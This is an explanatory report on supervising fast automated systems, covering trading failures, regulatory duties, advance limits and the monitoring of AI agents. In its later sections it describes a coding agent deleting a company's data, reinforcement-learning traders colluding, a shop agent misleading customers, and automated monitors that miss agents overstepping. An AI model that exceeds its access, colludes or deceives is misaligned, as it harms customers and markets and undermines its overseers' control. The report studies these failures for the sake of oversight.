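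One of the automatic controls was also too loose. It suspended trading in a share only after the price had moved 15 per cent since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error.

The trader was fully in the loop and could have spent ten minutes reading the warnings. But people who see many routine warnings learn to click past them, and an important warning is hard to find in a list of 711, most of them out of sight.

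### Two teams and the trader

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to notice problems once trading began. The team that usually monitored the firm's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave. It had handed over to a desk that mainly looked after outside clients at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader placed the order. Within seconds of the order's arrival, the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which the covering desk did not pass on. As share prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and checked the newswires to find out what was driving the market down.

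The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

At 9:07 a Citigroup trader checked a risk screen that should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed a growing $800 million position that would gain if prices fell. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

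The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings "all the more egregious" because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, a desk had tried to buy and sell the same shares for a client at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale until the auction had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring software did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

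### Watching totals instead of orders

Knight's trades came at 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to read, but the balance of one account was enough to show that something had gone badly wrong. At Citigroup, the value in the final confirmation box was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. A supervisor who can't follow individual orders can still monitor a total if the screen displays it next to the limit.

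A person is too slow to enforce a tight limit, however. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. Only an automatic control could have kept it within the limit. But if someone had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would have avoided at least eight-ninths of the positions, assuming they built up no faster at the start than later.

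More people watching might not have helped. Knight's senior staff were already looking at the right account, and Citigroup had two monitoring teams. Staff at Knight tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system, which is usually a mistake when every minute costs about $10 million. Like the guard beside the robot arm, they could have stopped the machine without understanding it, but they needed the firm to have decided in advance who could do so and when.

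Other failures in automated trading may leave people less time than this. Citigroup's trader had chosen an algorithm that spread its sales over the day, so it sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion in 14 minutes. An algorithm that sold everything at once could have done far more damage before the trader looked at the risk screen. Regulators also tend to investigate failures that they can trace to one firm, and a crash that ends in half a second may be much harder to trace.

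The speed of the orders is a poor excuse for what went wrong at Citigroup and Knight. Citigroup had nine years to copy a control from New York to London. Knight's staff spent several days installing the new code, and a colleague could have checked all eight servers before the market opened.

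## The legal duty to supervise trading algorithms

Regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup for breaking rules, and did not have to prove that any other trader had lost money. Since 2010, American and European rule-makers have turned the general idea of supervising a trading system into specific duties, many of which software has to perform because people are too slow.

### The market access rule

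Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended this practice by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight later broke. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar platform, and those that let customers use their access.

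The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls, which in practice require software, must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is outside an appropriate range.

People decide what limits the software should apply, because the rule gives no figures. Surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that polices American brokers under the SEC's oversight, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate.

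The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot switch them off to trade faster. A broker may delegate certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about who is ultimately trading. The delegating broker remains responsible for all the controls.

The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed," so a broker with sensible controls has not necessarily broken it if an unusual error gets past them. Knight could hardly make that argument about its $2 million limit, because no automatic control enforced it.

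### Rules written for human staff

Older American rules are about watching employees. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a broker that has "failed reasonably to supervise" someone under its supervision who broke securities law. The broker has a defence if it had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable". It must also have carried out its own duties under them and had no reason to think that anyone was ignoring them.

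A charge of failure to supervise, like a negligent supervision claim in West Virginia, requires someone else to have done wrong, which a program cannot do. If a bug floods the market with orders and no employee has violated anything, the charge may not apply. The SEC avoided this problem in its case against Knight because a broker breaks the market access rule by lacking the right controls.

FINRA's Rule 3110 also concerns people. It requires each firm to maintain a system for supervising its staff, write down its procedures and assign a qualified supervisor to each line of business. FINRA applied the rule to algorithms through guidance in Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015), which recommends practices for assessing risk, for developing, testing and running code, and for keeping compliance staff informed. These include tracking code changes and having a quick way to disable a faulty system. The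 notice is advice, but a firm that ignored it would probably have trouble showing that its supervision was reasonable.

Under FINRA's Notice 16-21, people with primary responsibility for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic share-trading strategies, or for supervising that work day to day, must register as securities traders and pass an exam. This partly fills the gap in the older rules, because a firm that can't supervise a program as a member of staff can supervise the registered person responsible for it.

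In futures markets, the CFTC's Rule 166.3 requires registered firms to "diligently supervise" how their partners, officers, employees and agents handle customers' accounts and carry out the firm's other registered business (17 C.F.R. § 166.3, eCFR). The wording dates from 1983 and does not mention software. Swap dealers, which trade as principals, have a similar rule of their own, according to the futures industry's trade association (FIA, 2024).

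The CFTC treats poor supervision as a violation in itself, so it does not have to prove that an employee broke the law. *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC*, which covers 2014 to 2023, concerns the bank's failure to feed billions of order messages into its surveillance software. Nearly all of them came from algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to an exchange. The CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty in 2024. Staff who read every alert would still have missed these orders, because the software never received them.

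In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for algorithmic traders, including testing and pre-trade limits. It withdrew them in 2020 and adopted three broad principles for exchanges. Another rule requires the firms that clear futures trades to screen electronic orders automatically against risk limits, but much of the rest of the duty to supervise still depends on how the word "diligently" is interpreted.

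### Europe's longer list

Article 17 of MiFID II, the 2014 directive that governs the EU's investment markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems with suitable limits, and to prevent those systems from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard usually known as RTS 6. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

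Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must test it separately from its live trading systems. The firm must limit the algorithm's orders and positions, and the number of instruments and trading venues the algorithm uses. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when it changed, who changed it and who approved it. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months.

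The standard also requires pre-trade controls on every order. According to the European Commission, these block orders outside a price range or above a maximum value or volume, and cap the number of messages. A "throttle" counts how often a strategy has repeated and, after a set number of times, shuts the system down until a designated person turns it back on. This control closely fits the failure at Knight, where old code kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

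ESMA gave more detailed guidance in its 2026 briefing, after reviewing firms' controls in response to the 2022 flash crash that Citigroup's error set off. ESMA says that traders should not be able to evade a hard block by splitting a large order, and that firms should apply value and volume limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm sends out. It also recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as retyping the order, to override a soft block. Retyping the order would have made the Citigroup trader look again at the quantity field.

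Every firm also needs a kill switch, which the standard calls "kill functionality". The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. To cancel selectively, it must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the switch or be able to contact someone who does. The switch can't reverse completed trades, so a firm may still own many unwanted shares after using it.

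| Rule | Tasks for software | Tasks for people |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Reject orders that break limits, report trades immediately | Set limits, monitor trade reports, review and certify the controls each year |
| SEC charge of failing reasonably to supervise | None specified | Set up and follow procedures to prevent violations by staff |
| FINRA Rule 3110 and its guidance | Recommended limits and ways to disable a system | Supervise staff, write procedures, test code, register strategy designers |
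| CFTC Rule 166.3 | None specified | Diligently supervise employees and agents |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Block orders, stop repeated executions, look for manipulation, raise alerts | Authorise deployment, set limits, monitor trading, respond to alerts, switch systems back on |

### The five-second alert

A European firm must have someone monitor its algorithms in real time while they are trading. This can be the trader in charge or a risk team that does not report to the trader and has the authority to challenge the trader. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the triggering event.

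The five-second limit applies to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible", but neither has a fixed deadline. This is realistic, because the right response to an alert may take a moment or an hour, but it means the standard does not guarantee that a person will act before the harm is done.

Knight's case shows what such an alert could achieve, although the company was trading in the United States, two years before MiFID II was adopted. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an alert at the five-second deadline would have come after roughly 7,500 trades and $12 million of positions. If someone had then taken a minute to understand the alert and press a kill switch, Knight would have been left with about $160 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion, and would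 have avoided most of the damage.

A firm can also meet the deadline for alerts without benefiting from it. At Citigroup, alerts arrived within seconds, but the covering desk failed to pass them on. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up on alerts and the authority to challenge traders, but this is harder to check than whether an alert arrived on time.

### Two Sigma and the weakness it knew about

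Two Sigma, a New York investment adviser that picks investments with computer models, lost control of its models, whereas the firms in the cases above lost control of their orders. The SEC (2025) announced in January that the company had settled charges of breaching its duties to clients by failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities, and of related compliance and supervisory failures.

The SEC found that employees at Two Sigma knew by March 2019 that too many people could alter the stored settings of models that were already trading clients' money. The firm did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

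Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. In September 2025, the SEC accused the former employee, Jian Wu, of manipulating the models to collect millions of dollars in pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). A court would have to decide whether the allegations are true.

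The speed of trading did not excuse the firm, which had more than four years to restrict access to a database. Watching the trades probably wouldn't have helped much, because an altered model can keep making trades that look normal, and a supervisor who doesn't know what the original model would have bought has nothing to compare them with. Supervising who could change the settings would have been useful, and RTS 6 requires roughly this by making firms record and approve changes.

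A negligence lawyer would find knowledge unusually easy to show in this case, because the SEC found that the firm knew of the problem. Wrongdoing by another person would also be easy to show. The SEC could charge the firm with failure to supervise because there was a person to supervise, and it would have had a harder time if the models had changed their own settings.

### Why other traders rarely sue

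Two Sigma's clients got money back because the firm owed them duties as their adviser. Someone who loses money trading when a stranger's algorithm goes wrong is in a much worse position, mainly because of the rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence. The rule covers any loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

The 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* shows how strict this can be. Contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 for four more batches that it had no power to melt, although the same careless act caused that loss too.

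American courts mostly reach similar results. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. The American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm, published in 2020, starts from the position that people have no general duty to avoid causing such losses by accident.

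The usual justification for limiting negligence claims over purely financial losses is that such losses spread too far. In a 1931 case about careless accountants, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Share trading is close to the worst case, because a runaway algorithm changes the price for everyone who trades while it is running and for anyone whose own program reacts to that price. Many of these traders gain. An investor who sold too cheaply would have to show what the price would otherwise have been, and if the court allowed the claim, thousands more could follow.

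The worry about the number of claims is reasonable, but acting on it lets a careless firm ignore most of the losses it causes. Other legal routes do little to change this. A private claim for securities fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule requires more than negligence. Courts have generally refused to let investors sue for a breach of FINRA's rules. Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices, but they set a high threshold, and after Knight's failure they canceled trades in only six stocks.

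Claimants do better when they have dealt with the defendant. After a software fault disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook's shares in 2012, investors whose orders had gone to Nasdaq sued the exchange. A federal judge allowed part of their negligence claim to proceed, and Nasdaq settled for $26.5 million in 2015. A customer may also have a contract claim, subject to any limits on liability in the broker's or exchange's terms.

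Regulators do most of the enforcement. They can act before anyone is harmed, and they don't have to work out who gained and who lost. But they have to choose which failures to investigate, and the fines usually go to the government, so a trader who lost money may not be compensated.

### What the programmer knew

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the best-known case about whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. It was a contract dispute, so the limits on claims for financial loss did not apply.

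Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies, and one of its own programs supplied most of the prices there. In April 2017, Quoine changed some login details but failed to update that program, which then lost access to outside market data and stopped placing orders. With few prices left, the platform wrongly calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically closed their positions at the best available price.

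The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too little data to calculate one. B2C2 therefore sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. This defence depended on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, from the writing of the program up to the moment of each trade. They could do so because the program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the fallback price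 as a precaution, not to exploit anyone's mistake, so the defence failed and B2C2 won on breach of contract.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened, and he considered the error obvious enough to justify undoing the trades. His approach is closer to ordinary intuitions about a price 250 times too high. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand, but it allows a windfall whenever the machines act before anyone can notice the error.

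The judges' reasoning suits fast machines because it concerns a time when a person could still think, although the judges were not deciding whether anyone had supervised a program carefully enough. A negligence claimant could similarly focus on what the deployer knew when it set the program's limits. Quoine would have avoided the dispute with a price collar, which would have rejected any trade so far from the market price.

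### Programs that keep learning

Looking to the programmer is less useful if the programmer did not choose the strategy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward, such as profit. The programmer selects the reward and the learning method, and may have no idea what the program will do. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law would have to develop further for computers that use artificial intelligence.

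*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which reinforcement-learning traders learned to earn more than they would have by competing, without communicating or being instructed to collude. Sometimes they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In other conditions, flaws in the learning process made all of them overcautious, which had much the same effect on profits. The study gives reason for concern because it shows that this can happen, but it does not show how often, since a simulated market is much simpler than a real one.

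In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, without their managers intending it or knowing. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors or markets. Investment Week's *Risks put on ‘steroids’ by unprecedented pace of tech and AI development* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in a speech in October that the pace of change had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse.

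Regulators have so far mostly tried to fit trading algorithms that use AI into the existing rules. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they retrain its machine-learning parts, and warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

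The US CFTC planned a public forum for 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) reports that the agenda included the question of which CFTC requirements might apply when an autonomous agent trades on someone's behalf. The agenda announced no regulatory decision. A 1983 supervision rule that lists "employees and agents" does not clearly settle the question, because the law of agency does not regard a program as an agent.

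Some scholars think adapting the old rules will not be enough. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that existing safeguards have become obsolete and "perilously inadequate" for AI trading. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) distinguishes cases where people deliberately misuse a program from cases where the program manipulates the market by itself. Rules that depend on intent or foreseeability are hard to apply when the program acts by itself. Azzutti recommends defining manipulation more by the harm it does, and regulating AI trading according to its risk from design to use.

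Some of the duties work poorly for a program that keeps learning while it trades. A test before deployment is evidence about the version the firm tested, and a program that adjusts itself after every trade will soon be different. The person who authorises it cannot know what it will learn, and a record of who made each change is of little use when the program made them all. A firm can avoid much of this by letting the program learn only on separate systems, then freezing and retesting it before it trades. That costs money, and the program will be slower to adapt when the market changes.

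The other controls still work on programs that learn their own strategies, so calling them "obsolete" goes too far. A price collar or a cap on order size applies to an order however the program chose it, and a kill switch cancels a learned strategy's orders as readily as a fixed one's. It is harder to catch a set of programs that learn to keep prices slightly too high, using orders of normal size at plausible prices. None of those orders would break a limit, and a trader watching the screen would see steady profits.

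## Limits set in advance and machines that watch machines

In most trading controls, people decide beforehand what the system may do, software enforces those decisions at the system's own speed, and people deal with the cases the software holds back. This is the main way to supervise machines that act faster than people, and engineers use versions of it in cars, on exchanges and with AI agents. It works best against harms that someone can describe, and preferably count, before they happen.

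### The argument

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that their users cannot learn enough to intervene before the action is over. Wiener's advice was to make sure that the purpose put into such a machine is the one its users really want. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, take up this warning and call their answer "judgment written in advance". The argument has five premises:

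1. Some machines do harm before a person can notice a fault, understand it and stop it.
2. People can foresee many kinds of harm before the machine runs, even if they cannot foresee the occasion.
3. They can write limits against those harms that software can check.
4. Software can apply the limits before an action takes effect.
5. The cases that the limits cannot settle are few enough, and can wait long enough, for people to decide them.

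If all five are true, people can control a machine they cannot keep up with. Someone who tells a broker to sell their shares if the price falls to £5 has this kind of control on a small scale, because the sale is their decision even if it goes through while they are asleep.

Nobody seriously disputes the claims about speed. A person cannot follow a stream of orders like Knight Capital's, but a program that only has to compare two numbers easily can. Most objections concern the claims about foresight and the leftover cases, which are weaker.

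### Size limits, permitted roads and automatic stops

The simplest tool is a fixed limit, such as the largest order a program may send or the most messages it may send per second. Choosing the limit and keeping it up to date is harder than enforcing it. For example, Citigroup left one of its thresholds for two years at a loose level set during the pandemic.

For vehicles, the equivalent is a list of permitted conditions, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the maximum speed. Engineers call this the operational design domain. In the Key Largo case, the victims argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. If the software could not have been switched on there, it would not have mattered how well George McGee supervised it. But a list of roads goes out of date quickly. For example, Waymo's cars drove into construction areas on freeways they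 were normally allowed to use.

Automatic emergency braking responds to the scene instead of a fixed list. Engineers decide beforehand how certain the software must be of a collision before it brakes, and the car then acts when the driver may not have time to. If the car itself fails, a safe stop slows it down and, if possible, moves it out of traffic. Once the car has stopped, the problem is less urgent, and remote staff can take minutes to deal with it.

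### Pausing and slowing a market

American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next morning. Exchanges used the 7 per cent halt four times in March 2020. A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, telephone each other and switch off a faulty program, whereas the five-second automatic pause in the 2010 flash crash mainly helped software.

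A speed bump is a much shorter delay. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. A person needs several hundred times as long to press a button, but the delay gives IEX's software time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can fill them at the old price.

In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change, frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A trader who reacts to news 10 microseconds sooner than another would benefit from being faster only if the auction happened to close within those 10 microseconds.

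*chance that speed decides = speed advantage ÷ interval between auctions*

*= 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000*

The rest of the time, both orders arrive for the same auction and the traders compete on price. A tenth of a second is still too short for human supervision, but batch auctions could help supervisors indirectly by making it easier for firms to run safety checks without losing trades. A check that takes 5 microseconds could make a firm lose many of today's races, but it would hardly ever matter in a batch auction.

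### Do advance limits count as oversight?

Limits set in advance can meet most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Someone who sets an order limit ahead of time can do so without rushing and is probably alert, so haste and boredom are minor problems. But the limit gives that person power over the system only if the software enforces it, and Knight's software did not enforce the $2 million limit on its account. A bonus tied to trading profits may also weaken the person's intention to oversee the system well.

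Knowledge is the weakest condition, because the person has to predict the situation instead of observing it.

| Tool | What people decide beforehand | Time for a person once it operates | Main weakness as oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on order size and rate | The largest order, the most messages | Ample, since the order waits or fails | The limit may not suit today's market |
| Permitted roads and conditions | Where and when the car may drive | Ample, if the car has not set off | Roads and weather change |
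| Emergency braking and safe stops | When to brake, how to stop | None before the stop, minutes afterwards | Sensors may miss the hazard |
| Market-wide halt | How far prices must fall | 15 minutes, or until the next day | Nobody can trade, even for good reasons |
| Speed bump | The length of the delay | None | Gives the supervisor no part to play |
| Frequent batch auctions | The interval between auctions | None at a tenth of a second | Gives the supervisor no part to play |

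Hard limits also do badly on tracking, the requirement that a machine respond to the reasons that matter. A size limit responds to the size of an order, whether or not the order is a mistake, much as the husky classifier responded to snow. It will block sensible large orders and pass foolish small ones. That may be acceptable in return for protection against a $444 billion typing error, but it means someone still has to review both what the limit blocks and what it lets through.

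### Harms that nobody wrote down

A limit does not prevent a harm that its author left out. Blycha and colleagues accept this and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system pursuing a goal will often push anything omitted from the goal to an extreme. They discuss an AI agent that runs an online shop. Its owner could cap its spending and restrict it to approved trading partners, and the agent could stay within both limits while misleading customers about prices.

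It is best to limit the damage as well as the causes, because a limit on damage helps even when nobody foresaw the cause. Nobody at Knight foresaw that an abandoned function would be reactivated, but a working cap on the account would have contained the loss anyway. A separate backup would have protected PocketOS in the same way. Such limits work for money, speed and deleted files, which software can count. They help less against deception or unfairness, where the harm has no obvious total.

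### When the monitor fails too

Deployers can add a second machine to watch the first. If safeguards fail independently, the chance that a harmful act gets past all of them is the product of their individual chances of missing it. Three independent monitors that each miss one harmful act in ten would together miss one in a thousand.

Safeguards often fail for the same reason. If three monitors all miss the same 2 per cent of faults, at least 20 faults in a thousand will get through, however well the monitors do on the rest. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would predict.

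Using different AI models may not be enough either. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members note that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures within and between firms even when the underlying models differ. For example, two banks might use different models but rely on the same cloud provider.

Blycha and colleagues recommend spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. This seems right, and it suggests that a sophisticated model is often better paired with a crude counter on a separate computer than with a second sophisticated model. The counter will miss subtle faults, but it is unlikely to share the model's blind spots.

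### False alarms

Suppose that 10 of a system's 100,000 daily actions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That monitor is very accurate by most standards, but it will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 10 are real. Its reviewer will waste time on 99 alarms out of 100. It is not surprising, then, that Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

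False alarms can also persuade designers to weaken the safeguard itself, as Uber did with its one-second delay before emergency braking.

Blycha and colleagues propose a separate limit on the rate of an AI agent's requests to a human. If the agent exceeds it, the software narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. This puts pressure on the deployer to fix the system instead of expecting the reviewer to read faster. The risk is that a manager who wants the work finished will raise the limit.

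### Stopping can hurt, and so can going slowly

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it that week. Many observers thought the rule made traders hurry to sell before trading stopped. Cruise's robotaxi also did much of its harm during a manoeuvre meant to be safe, when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

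An automated system's stop needs careful design, because the right response depends on the system and the situation. A trading firm may need to cancel its orders but keep the ability to sell what it already owns. A self-driving car needs a different response after hitting a person than after losing a sensor. Deployers should test these responses as thoroughly as normal operation, so that they know what the stop button does before an emergency.

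Competition is a harder problem, because a firm that adds delays may lose business to firms that don't. IEX has survived with its speed bump but handles only a few per cent of American share trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020. A rule that binds every firm avoids much of this problem, which is why the SEC could stop brokers from giving customers unchecked access to exchanges. Such a rule does not help firms compete with rivals in countries that lack it.

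### General-purpose AI agents

A trading program can do little more than send, change and cancel orders. A general-purpose AI agent can write software, send emails, spend money and give work to other agents, so its owner needs a much longer list of limits.

Kolt doubts that monitoring can fill the gaps. Watching a highly capable agent will be expensive if it works at superhuman speed and scale, and some of its work is hard to judge at any speed. The owner of the online shop might see every decision the agent made and still not know whether they were good. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not an adequate solution on its own. Kolt considers having AI agents monitor each other promising but risky, because the monitors have the same weaknesses and people may rely on them too heavily.

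Financial regulators have reached similar conclusions. In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned central bankers to expect further surprises from AI. According to Computer Weekly, she also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think retaining overall accountability is more important.

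### Setting the agent's agenda

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest philosophical account of overseeing an agent before it acts. In its main example, a research leader has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well not have the agent, but if she only reviews general patterns later, some of the harm will already have happened.

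She therefore writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when no rule covers a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent works within this agenda, and she then inspects the agent's record and revises the agenda for the next round.

The inspection matters because some harms only show up over many actions. The secretary might decline a week's worth of meetings, each for a good reason, and end up refusing mostly students who need supervision. A size limit would not catch this, and neither would a person who approved each refusal on its merits.

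In terms of meaningful human control, the agenda is supposed to make the agent track its owner's longer-term commitments as well as her immediate instructions. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this can fail: the agenda is badly written, the software cannot represent it properly, the agent does not comply, or the owner does not inspect the results. They also admit that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They say deployers should wait to use a high-risk agent if the technology cannot support real oversight of it.

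Waiting is probably the most demanding part of the proposal, and companies are the least likely to accept it. The account also covers only a single human principal. Baum and colleagues leave organisations and groups of interacting agents for later work, although many deployers are companies and some run several agents at once.

### Legal mandates checked before each act

Engineers traditionally control which data a user or program can reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) adds "action control", which is applied at the moment an AI system acts and governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. At PocketOS, a coding agent found a token that gave it access to almost everything. Action control could have let the agent read the data but blocked it from deleting them.

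Blycha and colleagues want such checks to carry legal authority. A responsible person approves a machine-readable mandate for the agent, and separate software checks each proposed act against it. The software can allow the act, deny it, forward it or refer it to the responsible person. Some clauses are simple tests, such as a maximum payment. Others require a judgment about language, such as whether a message misleads customers. The system uses a further evaluator for these, and that evaluator's mistakes can affect the result.

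This is stronger than the written safety rules that PocketOS relied on. If a clause had required a person to approve any deletion of stored data, the software could have held the request for as long as necessary. But someone would have had to write that clause, and the hosting company's system would have had to enforce it.

The proposal includes a legal version of the kill switch. When the responsible person withdraws an agent's authority, its digital credentials become invalid, as do those of any agents it created. Other participating organisations then refuse to deal with them. An organisation that misses the message can rely on an old credential until it expires. If credentials lasted one minute, an agent trading at Knight's rate of 1,500 trades a second could make another 90,000 trades. Agents running entirely outside the scheme could ignore it, except when they needed something from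 its members.

Blycha and colleagues describe their layers of safeguards in detail, and the mechanism is plausible, but they have not yet run the simulations meant to measure how much the safeguards reduce unlawful acts.

### Does anyone read the requests?

All these schemes send the difficult cases to a person, so they depend on that person reading what arrives. But in a 2012 study of Android users, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation.

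Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. A careful user would approve just as many if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, though it is often treated as proof. The only way to tell careful users from careless ones would be to plant bad requests and see whether users approve them.

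An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. That may be sensible when the agent is writing a draft they can correct, but it is dangerous when a deletion takes nine seconds.

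Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having another model make many of the decisions. In its tests, the automatic reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It is unclear whether the reviewer does better than a tired human, because nobody tested a human on the same 52 cases.

Deployers can at least ask reviewers fewer and better questions. A request to "delete the live customer database and its backups" is easier to judge than a line of code. Blycha and colleagues would also restrict the software to exactly the act the reviewer approved, and record each approval under the reviewer's name. The record would help investigators, but it could also make the reviewer a convenient person to blame when the workload was impossible. A court should probably consider how many requests the deployer sent the reviewer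 before it considers which ones the reviewer approved.

### Monitors for AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and its written reasoning about its plans.

Kolt's objection that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them holds for an alarm that nobody answers, but a monitor can also trigger an automatic block. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers safeguards or human review, but notes that the effectiveness of many of the techniques is poorly understood. If the monitor must approve an action before it takes effect, the monitor's speed matters less, because the agent has to wait. If it reviews actions afterwards,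 it has the same amount of time as a person would, though it can probably read faster.

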